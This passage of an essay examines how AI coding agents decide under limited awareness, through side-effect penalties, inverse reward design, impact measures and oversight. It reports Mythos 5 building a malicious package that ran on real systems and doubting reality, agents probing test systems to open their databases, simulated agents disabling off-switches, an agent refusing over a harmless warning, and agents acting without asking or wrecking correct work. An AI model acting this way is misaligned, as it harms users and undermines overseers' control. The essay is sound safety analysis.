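EV(M + P) − EV(M),

where EV is expected value. More generally, the agent should make a change to its master plan whenever the change increases the plan's expected value. Sometimes it has to change several things at once. If the truck's agent has already decided on the overloaded trip, replacing it with a trip for the gold alone would lower the value from 15 to 9. Only by replacing it with two trips does the agent reach 18.

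This is much less demanding than a complete life plan, but it depends on an assumption that Pollock states openly. He supposes that the value of two plans together is ordinarily the sum of their separate values, and that a manageable amount of reasoning will reveal the exceptions. The assumption is plausible for his main example, a planetary rover, because the rover made all the plans itself and can check a new one against them. But the copies in the shared codebase can each improve their own master plan and still break the merged program, because one master plan includes renaming the function and another includes a call to its old name.

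If every copy could see all the plans, the copies could notice such conflicts but not always resolve them. Once two of the five copies have adopted $50 plans, the budget is gone and the other three can add nothing. Replacing one $50 plan with two $20 plans would raise the total from 20 to 26, and replacing the other with three more $20 plans would raise it to 40. Each change requires a copy to give up the plan that is best for its own task, so someone with authority over all five has to make it. That person needs to know each plan's cost and value, but not how the copies will carry it out.

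## Consequences the task model has no place for

A penalty for a lost job, a value for each exit and a price on spending all improve a task model, but each adds something its designer already knew about, so they don't help with a consequence that nobody has thought of.

### Unlikely and unthought-of

Suppose the coding agent has checked that no one else is using the machine, so the restart is worth 0.95 and the private copy 0.90. The database also holds a queue of messages to customers, and there is a 0.002 chance that a restart will send them all twice, a loss of 50. An agent that knew this would value the restart at 0.85 and choose the copy. If the loss were 5,000, it would value the restart at −9.05. An agent whose task model omits the queue values the restart at 0.95 in both cases.

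Unawareness therefore differs from a low probability, which still counts when the stakes are high and can rise with new evidence. Zabell (1992) points out in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that unawareness also differs from a probability of zero. Someone who gives an event a probability of zero has considered it and ruled it out, while someone who never considered it may find it quite plausible once it happens but has no earlier opinion to revise.

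Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision without more evidence or reflection. By this standard, an agent that read about message queues in training but doesn't connect them with the restart is unaware of the danger. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, calls unawareness radical if the person could not even imagine the possibility. The agent may correct its oversight by thinking more, but it would need a new concept to overcome radical unawareness.

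Partition invariance, which lets a coarse outcome stand for many finer ones, does not help here. The agent would need a probability and a value for "messages sent twice" to include it in the average for "tests pass", and it has neither. Someone who knew about the queue could give the agent the right average, 0.85 for the restart, without explaining why. An average based on experience could also include the loss, if whoever recorded the experience noticed the duplicate messages.

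### When unawareness does no harm

Some unawareness is harmless. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when the best choice in a person's small world is also part of the best plan for someone aware of everything relevant. They describe the world with yes-or-no propositions. Some depend on nature, such as whether a hurricane hits Galveston, and others on the person's choices, such as whether she buys flood insurance. She considers only some of each kind.

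They give two conditions that together guarantee a correct choice. The first concerns her utility. Let u be the utility of the consequences she considers and v the utility of those she doesn't. Her total utility must have the form

U = u + v + k·u·v,

where k is a constant, and 1 + ku and 1 + kv are always positive. In addition, u may depend only on propositions she considers, and v only on those she doesn't. The second condition is that the events she considers are statistically independent of those she doesn't.

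If k is zero, total utility is a sum and the first condition is enough. Otherwise, we can rewrite the formula as

1 + kU = (1 + ku)(1 + kv).

Because of independence, the expected value of this product equals the product of the two expected values. Her small-world choice affects only the first factor. The act with the highest expected u maximises that factor if k is positive and minimises it if k is negative, and in both cases this maximises U. Constant absolute risk aversion over money is a special case, with k = −1 on a suitable scale.

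Suppose the owner of the online shop has a second shop that the agent doesn't know about, and each shop is busy on half the days. One repair is worth 1 on the first shop's busy days and nothing on its quiet days, while another is always worth 0.45. The second shop earns 1 on its own busy days and nothing on its quiet days. If both shops do well on the same day, the owner values the two together at 1.5 instead of 2, so k is −0.5. When the shops' busy days are unrelated, the first repair gives an expected total of 0.875 and the second 0.8375, so the agent is right to choose the first. When the shops are busy on the same days, the first repair gives only 0.75 and the second still gives 0.8375. The agent chooses the first anyway, which is now wrong, although nothing it does affects the second shop.

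The message queue breaks the first condition. The agent considers the restart, but the restart changes a consequence the agent doesn't consider, so v depends on something that only u may depend on. Every side effect an agent is unaware of breaks the condition in the same way. The agent can't check for itself whether the condition holds, because it would have to know what it was leaving out.

A choice that breaks the conditions can still be right, because they are sufficient but not necessary. Steele and Stefánsson mention Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people saw imported coal as a viable alternative. The decision-makers did not consider climate change, but it would have given them another reason to choose hydropower.

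Grant and Quiggin extend their result to a person who becomes aware of more propositions over time and forgets none. If the conditions hold at each stage, she will still regard her earlier decisions as the right ones, leaving aside any information about which events occurred. Telling her about more possibilities would then only give her more to compute, but it may improve her choice when the conditions fail. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that the conditions are quite stringent.

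### New outcomes and new states

Savage's theorem assumes a fixed list of states and a fixed list of outcomes. Dietrich lets both lists change. Either list can be too short or too coarse. For example, the list of states is too short if a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island doesn't think of a tsunami, and too coarse if the planner thinks of one but doesn't distinguish the directions it could come from.

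Dietrich proves that a person's preferences satisfy six axioms modelled on Savage's if and only if she maximises expected utility at each stage of awareness and revises her utilities and probabilities by three rules:

- She may change the zero point and unit of her utility scale, but otherwise the utilities of outcomes that remain on her list stay the same.
- She may multiply the probabilities of all the events that remain on her list by a common factor.
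- Enough events, such as sequences of coin tosses, keep the same probability however she describes the world.

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to passing all the tests, 0.6 to passing most of them and 0 to passing none. If it then thinks of a fourth outcome, the first rule allows it to change these utilities to 10, 6 and 0, but not to 10, 8 and 0, because the second change would alter how it compares gambles among the three old outcomes.

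The rules place no limit on the utility of the fourth outcome. They also barely constrain the utilities that result when the agent splits an old outcome. Once "all tests pass" becomes "all tests pass, messages sent once" and "all tests pass, messages sent twice", the original is no longer on the list, and the two new utilities don't have to average to the old one. Probabilities of redescribed events can change too. In Dietrich's example, someone finds "war" between two countries likely but, after splitting it into one country attacking or the other attacking, finds both unlikely. Becoming aware of the queue can therefore change the agent's choice without violating any axiom.

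New outcomes may also require new states, as they did for the shared service. The agent can't represent the restart correctly until its states record whether the queue is full. Dietrich suggests that someone in this position might ignore the act or misperceive it as one she can represent, as an agent does when it represents the restart as harmless.

### Keeping the old odds

In 2013, the economists Karni and Vierø proposed a similar rule for probabilities, which they call reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, when a person becomes aware of something new, the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same.

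Suppose a login page has stopped working, and the agent puts the probability of a database fault at 0.6, a network fault at 0.3 and a programming error at 0.1. It then realises that the site's security certificate may have expired. If it gives this a probability of 0.2, the old probabilities become 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, still in the ratio 6:3:1. A database repair remains twice as likely to work as a network repair, because neither would help with an expired certificate.

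But the rule doesn't determine how much probability the certificate should get, and the agent's best first step depends on that number. The agent should repair the database first if the certificate gets 0.2, but if it gets 0.5, the probability of a database fault falls to 0.3 and the agent should renew the certificate first. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) emphasises that the rule leaves this probability open and proposes an extra assumption to narrow it down.

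Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that even the old ratios should not always be preserved. They describe someone who thinks tonight's foreign film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and then realises that the difficulty of the language also matters. At first sight, this gives her no reason to change the ratio.

Suppose instead that she already knew that the cinema caters to language learners but had never connected this with difficulty. She now expects an easy film. If half of the French films and one in eight of the German ones are easy, the odds of German to French become 2 × ⅛ to 1 × ½, or 1 to 2, so French is now twice as likely as German. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that, in general, greater awareness changes how a person understands the relations between propositions, including old ones. No clear line then separates the beliefs that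 her discovery affects from those it leaves alone. They accept the rule under its advocates' more restrictive assumptions, but not as a general requirement of rationality.

A defender could reply that the film-goer first gained a concept, then used it to draw a conclusion from something she knew, and that only the second step changed the ratio. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, similarly divides awareness growth into two stages, and holds that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can say how beliefs should follow. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, however, argues that no plausible restriction on the general version of the rule gives the right results. Dietrich's version avoids this particular case by giving no guidance, because splitting every state by difficulty leaves none of the old states on the list.

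### Renting an Alfa

If new considerations can overturn a choice in many ways, it may be better to plan for reversals than to forbid them. In *Defeasible Decisions*, the computer scientist R. P. Loui treats each small-world calculation as an argument that a fuller calculation can defeat.

His example is a choice between renting an Alfa and renting an economy car. The economy car has a utility of 2. There is a 0.4 chance that his department will pay for the Alfa, in which case renting it is worth 10. Otherwise it is worth −1. The Alfa's expected utility is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, so he should rent it. He then considers how his department's chairman will react, which lowers the Alfa's two values to 8 and −4. Its expected utility is now 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.8, so the economy car is better. This argument defeats the first one because it takes more into account.

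Changing his mind needn't lead him to pay for both cars, which would be a sure loss, because on Loui's view no one would commit to the second car while still committed to the first. Having rented the Alfa, he would compare keeping it with cancelling. If cancelling costs 0.5, he switches and ends up with 1.5. If it costs 1.5, he keeps the Alfa and ends up with 0.8. He avoids the sure loss in both cases, but he is worse off than if he had thought of the chairman before renting, by 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

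Considering more doesn't always lead to a better choice either. Suppose his friends' delight at the Alfa would add 3 whether or not the department pays. The Alfa is then worth 3.8, so the original choice was right and the more detailed argument about the chairman led to a worse one. Loui allows for such reversals, since a third argument can defeat the second and reinstate the first. But he stops when time runs out, which may happen after the second argument and before the third.

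Loui's method suits an agent that already has the relevant facts but hasn't connected them. It can't produce a consideration the agent can't represent, and it doesn't identify which acts are worth delaying while the agent thinks.

### Leaving room for the unknown

Before it knows what is missing, an agent can set aside some probability for "something else", a catch-all possibility. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a way to calculate it in 1838. If there are t known kinds of outcome and N observations so far, the next observation will be of a new kind with probability

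1 / (N + t + 1).

If t kinds of outcome are known at the start and N outcomes have since been observed, a known kind seen n times has a probability of (n + 1) / (N + t + 1) of occurring next. Zabell explains the rule with an urn that starts with t balls of different colours and one black ball. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, except the black ball, which goes back with a ball of a new colour. If an agent knows three kinds of result from a restart and has a record of 96 restarts, the next restart has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a new kind. Giving the black ball five times the weight of each other ball raises this to about 4.8%.

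Zabell shows that the rule is less arbitrary than it looks, because it follows from a theory in which the order of observations doesn't matter and the observer knows nothing about the categories in advance. Restarts may not fit those assumptions, since an engineer can change overnight what depends on the database. The rule also gives the same one in 100 chance whether the 96 restarts produced many new kinds of result or none, so someone has to choose a sensible weight for the black ball.

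To make a decision, the agent needs a value for the catch-all as well as a probability. That value must be able to differ between acts, because an equal expected loss for every act leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the restart and the private copy each have a one in 100 chance of an unknown effect, and the average loss from such an effect is 1 for the copy, which is mostly isolated. The copy is then worth 0.89, and it beats the restart if the average loss from a restart's unknown effects is more than 6. People who run many databases may have records that support such a figure, but it will be too low if the worst kind of accident hasn't happened yet.

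An agent may have good reason to believe in possibilities it can't name. Grant and Quiggin hold that a person in their logical framework can't know for certain that she is unaware of something, but can infer it from experience. Steele and Stefánsson likewise argue that people can learn which situations tend to produce surprises, even though they can't predict the surprises. An agent could learn, for example, to expect more surprises on an old shared server than in a fresh copy.

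### When every hypothesis is false

The agent could also treat surprise as evidence that its boundary is wrong. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't do this by itself, because it only moves probability among the hypotheses the agent already has. Many of its guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among those hypotheses and has positive probability.

In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain why this assumption is a problem for an agent that is part of its environment. To model that environment exactly, the agent would have to contain a complete model of itself. Even for AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis, the proofs that it acts well rely on a realizability assumption.

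Without realizability, one guarantee about prediction still holds. If an agent gives a hypothesis prior probability π, the probability it assigns to any evidence is at least π times the probability the hypothesis assigns. The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most log(1/π). But its beliefs may never converge, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be wrong.

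Suppose a test passes half the time, but an agent assumes the pass rate is either 25% or 75% and starts out considering them equally likely. Each pass triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each failure divides them by three. After 100 runs, the numbers of passes and failures will typically differ by about eight, so the agent will have odds of about 6,500 to 1 in favour of one rate, even though both are wrong. If the runs continue indefinitely, the rate it favours will keep switching between the two.

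The agent could notice the problem by checking how well its preferred hypothesis fits the evidence, as well as whether it fits better than the other. The 75% hypothesis predicts about 75 passes in 100 runs, give or take about 4, so a result near 50 should make the agent look for a third hypothesis.

In *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, Huttegger (2017) argues that Bayesian methods can still work in a large world if a learner applies them to whatever information she has, but that this isn't enough to show that her learning is rational in a wider setting. For example, the agent with two hypotheses updates perfectly and is still almost certain of something false. In *Large Worlds* (Huttegger, 2017), he looks for learning methods that remain open to conceptual change. De Morgan's rule is open in this sense because it can add a category whenever something new appears.

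Surprise helps only if the agent sees something surprising. If customers complain to someone else about the duplicate messages, the agent will go on restarting databases. The first surprise may also be the disaster itself. An agent that is too sensitive will raise false alarms. If each of 1,000 independent observations has a one in 1,000 chance of looking strange, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. A surprised agent can also explain the evidence away, as Mythos 5 did when it took the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation.

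### Acts that can be undone

An agent can prefer reversible acts without estimating the probability or severity of the consequences it has missed. It can delete the private copy if the copy causes trouble, but nobody can unsend a message. In this example, the preference lowers the chance of passing the tests by 0.05. This is worthwhile if the restart's unforeseen harms exceed those of the copy by more than 0.05 on average.

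The agent uses the same task model that left out the queue to judge whether an act is reversible, so a restart looks easy to reverse because the database comes back. It may be safer to judge an act by what it can reach than by the effects the agent can list. A copy with no network connection can't send messages, whether or not the agent knows about them. Someone still has to make sure there is no connection, which Anthropic's testers failed to do in the hacking exercises.

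A preference for reversible acts can also rule out the best option. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a simplified version of a decision in 1920s Australia, where a conservationist can release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus or keep uprooting the plants by hand. She doesn't consider that the moth might attack native plants instead. A rule against irreversible acts would have prevented the release, which would have been a mistake because the moth eradicated the cactus. Other pest controls introduced in Australia ended badly. Uprooting the plants by hand would also have had irreversible effects if the cactus had kept spreading.

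Waiting is often less of a problem for a coding agent than it was for the conservationist, so the agent can ask someone before it restarts anything. Asking will protect the customers only if that person knows about the queue.

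## What a utility function over task outcomes can specify

A designer who knows everything about the shared machine, including the message queue, still has to decide how much utility to assign to "tests pass" in the agent's goal. The right value depends on much more than whether the tests pass.

### The value of "tests pass"

Let V be the value of everything that happens in the wider world, by the standard of the people the agent works for and affects. A correct task utility gives each task outcome o the value

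u*(o, s, a) = E(V | o, s, a),

which is the average of V given the outcome, the state s in which the agent acted and the act a that led to the outcome. The average covers everything the task model omits, including what the agent does later and how other people respond. Weighting these values by the probabilities of the outcomes gives E(V | s, a), the act's expected value in the wider world. An agent with accurate probabilities that maximises this total chooses the best act. (Because u* can vary with the state, the agent doesn't need Savage's microcosm condition.)

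Passing the tests with a restart had a utility of 0.8 earlier, because the restart had a 0.4 chance of destroying a job and that loss reduced utility by 0.5. The table shows how the utility of 0.8 changes with the setting. The private copy has a utility of 0.90 in every setting.

| Setting | Value of passing with a restart | Expected value of a restart | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 chance of a running job | 0.8 | 0.75 | Copy |
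| Quieter machine, 0.05 chance of a running job | 0.975 | 0.925 | Restart |
| Agent checks first and finds the machine free | 1 | 0.95 | Restart |
| 0.4 chance of a job, but colleagues save their work often, so losing one costs 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.91 | Restart |

If a designer works out the values on the quieter machine and uses the same goal on the busier one, the agent restarts the database and loses 0.15. If the designer works them out on the busier machine and uses the goal on the quieter one, the agent uses the copy when it should restart, and loses 0.025.

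The agent's policy can also change how much utility is lost with a job, because it affects other people's habits. Suppose colleagues save their work often only because the agent keeps restarting the database, and the interruptions from saving lower utility by 0.05. Restarting is then worth 0.86 and using the copy 0.85, so restarting is right each time. If the agent always used the copy, colleagues would save less often and a lost job would again lower utility by 0.5. Using the copy would then be right each time, with a value of 0.90. Each goal is correct for the behaviour it produces, so the agent can see that always using the copy is better only by comparing whole policies.

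### A goal that leaves something out

In practice a goal covers only some of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when this makes optimisation harmful. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a goal whose value rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and the robot changes the world until that value is as high as possible.

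Suppose the true value is √x + √y, with x + y = 10, and the robot's goal includes only x. If the robot starts at (2, 8), then as it increases x, the true value rises from 4.24 to 4.47 at (5, 5), returns to 4.24 at (8, 2) and falls to 3.16 at (10, 0). It can't fall further because y can't go below zero. If the true value is ln x + ln y instead, it is 3.22 at (5, 5), 2.20 at (9, 1) and −2.30 at (9.99, 0.01), and it falls without limit as y approaches zero.

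Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its minimum. Their main theorem shows that this can make the true value arbitrarily low when, for every level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any incomplete goal, any missing attribute and any level u, the true value ends up at u or lower if the attribute's minimum is low enough. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete goal for which this result does not hold.

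The proof takes the state that scores best on the goal among all those worth at least u. The robot can convert a little of the missing attribute in that state into an attribute the goal counts. The new state scores higher than any state worth at least u, so the robot's optimum must be worth less than u. The section on side effects gives a bound on an agent's shortfall, but that bound offers no protection here because the spread of the omitted loss has no upper limit.

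This result may not fully apply to a coding agent, because the robot in the model always gains from having more of something, whereas a program can't do better than pass all its tests. But an agent can nearly always raise its chance of passing a little further, and doing so may use up things the goal ignores. The theorem also doesn't determine how soon the harm begins. In the example, moving the first three units from y to x is an improvement.

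One remedy is to hold every missing attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the goal is then a gain in true value, if the goal gives the counted attributes the right relative values. However, a robot that starts at (2, 8) can do nothing, because raising x would lower y. If it starts at (2, 3) with five units unused, it can increase x to 7, which raises the true value from 3.15 to 4.38. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

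The other remedy is to let the person replace the goal at regular intervals. If the robot is the worst possible one, which might destroy a large amount of y for a tiny gain in x, she can only switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, she can do better by including in the goal the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. At (2, 8), value rises at a rate of 0.35 per unit of x and 0.18 per unit of y, so she tells the robot to increase x. She stops it at (5, 5), where the rates are equal. If she stops it only after it has passed (8, 2), she is worse off than if she had never used it.

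Combining the remedies works best in theory. The person repeatedly gives the robot the attributes with the highest and lowest rates while the robot holds the others constant, and this converges to the best state. But she has to be able to see every attribute, react faster than the robot changes the world, and keep the power to change its goal. The first requirement fails in the shared database case if nobody notices the duplicate messages.

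### Does a small world make alignment less urgent?

The economist Wim Naudé (2023) draws a more reassuring lesson from Savage. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, he argues that expected utility confines AI systems to small worlds. Designers restrict the data and algorithms of narrow systems such as chatbots and search engines, and these systems can only plan in advance, not leave decisions until a situation arises. He concludes that concerns about alignment "may lose urgency" and suggests calling the remaining problems safety issues. He thinks the alignment problem proper would arise if AI systems began to improve themselves repeatedly, which he believed they could not do in 2023.

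This argument is flawed because it draws a conclusion about what an agent's actions do from a premise about the model the agent calculates with. A restart can destroy a colleague's running job even if the agent's task model contains only a database and a set of tests. Mythos 5 planned inside a fictional company's network, but 15 real systems ran its malicious package.

Naudé's own mathematics allows for this. He first writes the agent's problem as choosing the option with the highest expected utility, then adds C, the costs or benefits its choice has for others:

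L* = argmax E[U(L) − C(L)],

where L is a lottery, his term for an option with uncertain results. He calls these unintended consequences a formidable problem. An agent that maximises U alone leaves out C, and a narrower task doesn't make C any smaller.

He also describes simulated savers that learned to save well with little wealth but didn't save optimally when moved to a wealthy setting. Savers trained in the wealthy setting did badly in the poor one. So an agent may plan well in one small world but have to act in another.

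His conclusion holds for systems whose actions are as confined as their models. A chess program that can only move pieces on a screen is unlikely to hurt anyone, however narrow its goal. If he means only that "safety" is a better word than "alignment" for a destroyed job, his point is hard to dispute, but changing the word doesn't make the problem less urgent.

### Writing a richer goal

A designer can add the missing effects to an incomplete goal and give each a weight. The agent then ranks its acts by the new total. For example, a penalty of 0.5 for a lost job was enough to make the coding agent choose the private copy.

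Listing more attributes in the goal does not guarantee a good outcome, because the missing-attributes theorem applies to every goal that omits any attribute. Suppose three attributes share 15 units and the true value is ln x + ln y + ln z. If the goal counts x and y correctly but omits z, the robot still drives z towards zero, and the true value falls without limit.

A list of harms written for one task also tends to fit other tasks badly. Chen and colleagues needed a separate harm test for each task in their benchmark, because what counts as harm depends on the task and on how its wording could mislead the agent. Emptying the source file was the harm in the file-merging task, but a user who asks an agent to delete old data might want the file emptied.

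A designer can instead list what the agent may change and treat everything else as forbidden, so that an effect nobody thought of counts against the act. *Task Success Is Not Enough* scores office agents this way, and its lists match people's judgments reasonably well. Three reviewers judged a sample of the agents' changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. The benchmark's verdicts matched theirs on 72 of the 78 changes where they reached a clear majority.

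The result depends heavily on how strict the list of permitted changes is. Allowing every change that stays inside the organisation would halve the share of runs with a violation. The list also covers only changes that someone can record. Restarting a database may be on the list because the designer, like the agent, didn't know about the queue.

### The written goal as evidence

A designer usually tests a goal in a few settings and adjusts it until the agent behaves well there. As *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) explains, the final version is then likely to produce good behaviour in those settings, so it is only evidence about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a method.

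They assume that the reward for a route is a weighted sum of features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. The agent receives the weights w̃ that the designer wrote and the training environment M for which she wrote them. It then calculates a probability for each possible set of true weights w:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that an agent following the written goal would encounter in M, and β measures how good the designer is at writing goals. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for all the goals she could have written. A set of weights is more likely to be the true one if the written goal produces behaviour that scores well under those weights, compared with the alternative goals.

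Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training maps contain grass and dirt but no lava. A goal that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same routes on those maps, so the robot learns nothing from her leaving lava out, and its belief about lava does not change. Similarly, a coding agent whose designers tested it only on single-user machines should not conclude that other users' jobs are worthless.

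How the agent uses its uncertainty matters as much as having it. Suppose it thinks that a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −5, 0 or 5, and that crossing it saves two steps that cost 1 each. The shortcut is worth 2 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over possible rewards is the same as planning with the average reward, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the plan. Their agent plans for the worst of the rewards it considers plausible, which makes the shortcut worth −3, so it goes around the lava.

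In simulations on maps where 5% of the squares were lava, this agent avoided the lava far better than one that took the written goal literally. It did almost as well when it worked from 50 raw measurements per square instead of terrain labels. It did much worse when it relied on labels from a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, so the agent could not tell the two apart when it reasoned about rewards. Uncertainty about the goal can't make up for a task model that merges the harmful case with a harmless one.

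The method also works only if the agent's initial range of possible rewards includes something close to the true one. That range may need to be wider than the set of goals a designer can write, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows for this. An agent that plans for the worst avoids good surprises too, such as a pot of gold that never appeared in training. Its caution also depends on where we set the zero point for features. If we set it at the features of one of two acts, the agent chooses that act unless the other is better under every plausible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results with the average features from training, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

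### Penalising effects outside the task

An impact penalty discourages the agent from changing the world much, without requiring anyone to decide which changes are bad. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by its effect on what the agent could still achieve. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i after taking act a in state s. The agent then maximises

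R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this attainable utility preservation.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to finish the colleague's job, keep disk space free and keep the website online, and that the agent could score 10 on each after doing nothing. A restart lowers the first score to 6, and a private copy lowers the second to 9.5. With λ = 0.67, the restart is worth 0.95 − 0.67 × 4/30 = 0.861 and the copy is worth 0.90 − 0.67 × 0.5/30 = 0.889, so the agent chooses the copy. If λ is below about 0.43, it chooses the restart.

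Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent most side effects in small simulated worlds, so the goals need not resemble what people want. An agent that can still pursue many different goals can probably still pursue the right one. The table compares their method with an ordinary learner and with relative reachability, an earlier measure from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

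| Behaviour to avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling an off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

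The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how the penalty is defined. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it stops the pallet, because the pallet's normal movement counts as a change. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it rescues the vase to collect the reward and then puts it back on the conveyor belt to break. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each act with doing nothing at that moment. They also penalise increases in ability, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal. A version that looked only one step ahead still disabled the switch, because most of the effect came later. With λ above 1, their agents never reached the goal square.

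Random auxiliary goals worked because the state recorded where the crate and the vase were. If a task model has no variable for the colleague's job, no goal defined on its states can depend on the job, so the restart carries no penalty. The penalty also measures the agent's own abilities, and sending every customer the same message twice may annoy thousands of people while leaving the agent as able as before to pursue any goal it might have.

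*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method scales to complex environments. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt it to language-model agents by replacing the Qᵢ with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. They also adjust λ after every action. With a target of one violation in 20 actions, each observed violation raises λ 19 times as much as each safe action lowers it. In tests on software tasks, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned, and the violation rate stayed close to the target. But λ rises only when someone observes the harm, so sending duplicate messages would count as a safe action if nobody reported them.

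### Smaller goals and shorter reach

A designer can also build an agent that accepts any result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, a proposal Naudé mentions that is based on a 1956 idea of Herbert Simon's. In the square-root example, a robot told to bring x up to 5 stops at the best possible state, but one told to bring x up to 9 stops at (9, 1), where the true value is 4.0, lower than at the start. The right threshold depends on things the goal leaves out. If a 90% chance of passing the tests is good enough, the restart and the private copy both qualify, and the agent may choose either. This kind of goal reduces the pressure towards extreme acts but doesn't favour harmless ones.

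Limiting what the agent can reach removes acts from the list instead of changing their values. The designer needs to know which systems matter but not how bad each kind of damage would be. But some of the removed acts would have been useful, such as restarting an empty machine.

Such a limit has to be a real barrier. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, found that agents systematically probed the test system, for example by trying to open its databases. How often they did this depended mainly on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. GPT-5.4 made 59 times as many attempts with the Codex harness as with another one. A designer who tests an agent's restraint with one harness, then switches to another, may therefore be relying on a limit that no longer exists.

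### Asking when the boundary is in doubt

An agent that is unsure whether an effect matters can ask someone who knows. Suppose a robot comes to a square that is equally likely to be lava, worth −5, or gold, worth 5. Crossing without asking is worth 0 on average, and a robot that plans for the worst stays away, so it misses any gold. If the robot can ask first, it crosses only when the square is gold and gets 2.5 on average, minus the value lost by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential.

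Current agents often don't ask even when told to. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, every model was instructed to ask a short question instead of guessing if a request was ambiguous. The models acted first in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks, ranging from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 10.6% for standalone items and 76.1% for items in a series or thread, so the agents asked least often where a wrong guess could spread to related items. Some of these cases are debatable, since reviewers agreed that a question was necessary in only 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they examined.

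Having the agent preview its changes lowered task success less than requiring confirmation did, but it clearly reduced violations for only one of the three models tested. Agents can also be cautious about the wrong things. In *ClawsBench*, GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 runs after reading a harmless warning that authentication was disabled. With a different harness, it continued despite the same warning.

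The answer may also be wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what agents do when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. The agent can't reach the facts that would refute the accusation, but the files it can read support the existing work. Agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to admit the supposed mistake and then "correct" it, while stronger models often found the evidence for the work and damaged it anyway. An agent that defers to people therefore needs some way to weigh what they tell it. A check that looked for a live signal before allowing a change cut the harm by 74% in a replay of the runs.

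An agent also has to notice that there is a question to ask. For most of the run, Mythos 5 wrote as if it already knew whether its targets were real, though a tester could have told it if it had asked.

### Incomplete goals and impossible ones

No utility function defined only on task outcomes can rank the private copy above the restart while still preferring that the tests pass. The restart passes the tests more often, so any function that assigns passing a higher utility than failing ranks the restart higher. A function ranks the copy higher only if it assigns failing a higher utility than passing, and an agent with that function would rather break the program. The missing-attributes theorem and the side-effect benchmarks also support the conclusion that task utilities are incomplete specifications.

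Most of these arguments can't support the much stronger claim that no utility function could serve, because they assume that one could. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a true utility U, and their combined remedy reaches U's maximum. Inverse reward design is meant to recover a true reward, and attainable utility preservation is meant to keep the agent able to pursue one. The problem they address is that nobody can write the function down. In a trivial sense, some function always fits, namely the one that gives 1 to every history in which the agent behaves as it should and 0 to every other. But to write that function, a designer would already have to know how the agent should behave in every situation.

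The stronger claim needs an argument that people's values don't rank all acts. Shafer's view that people construct their preferences as they analyse a decision is one such argument. Cases in which some consequences favour an act and others count against it provide another. Disagreement between people is a third problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to later work, but they cite Eckersley (2018), who argues against rigid objective functions and wants agents to remain uncertain about their objectives.

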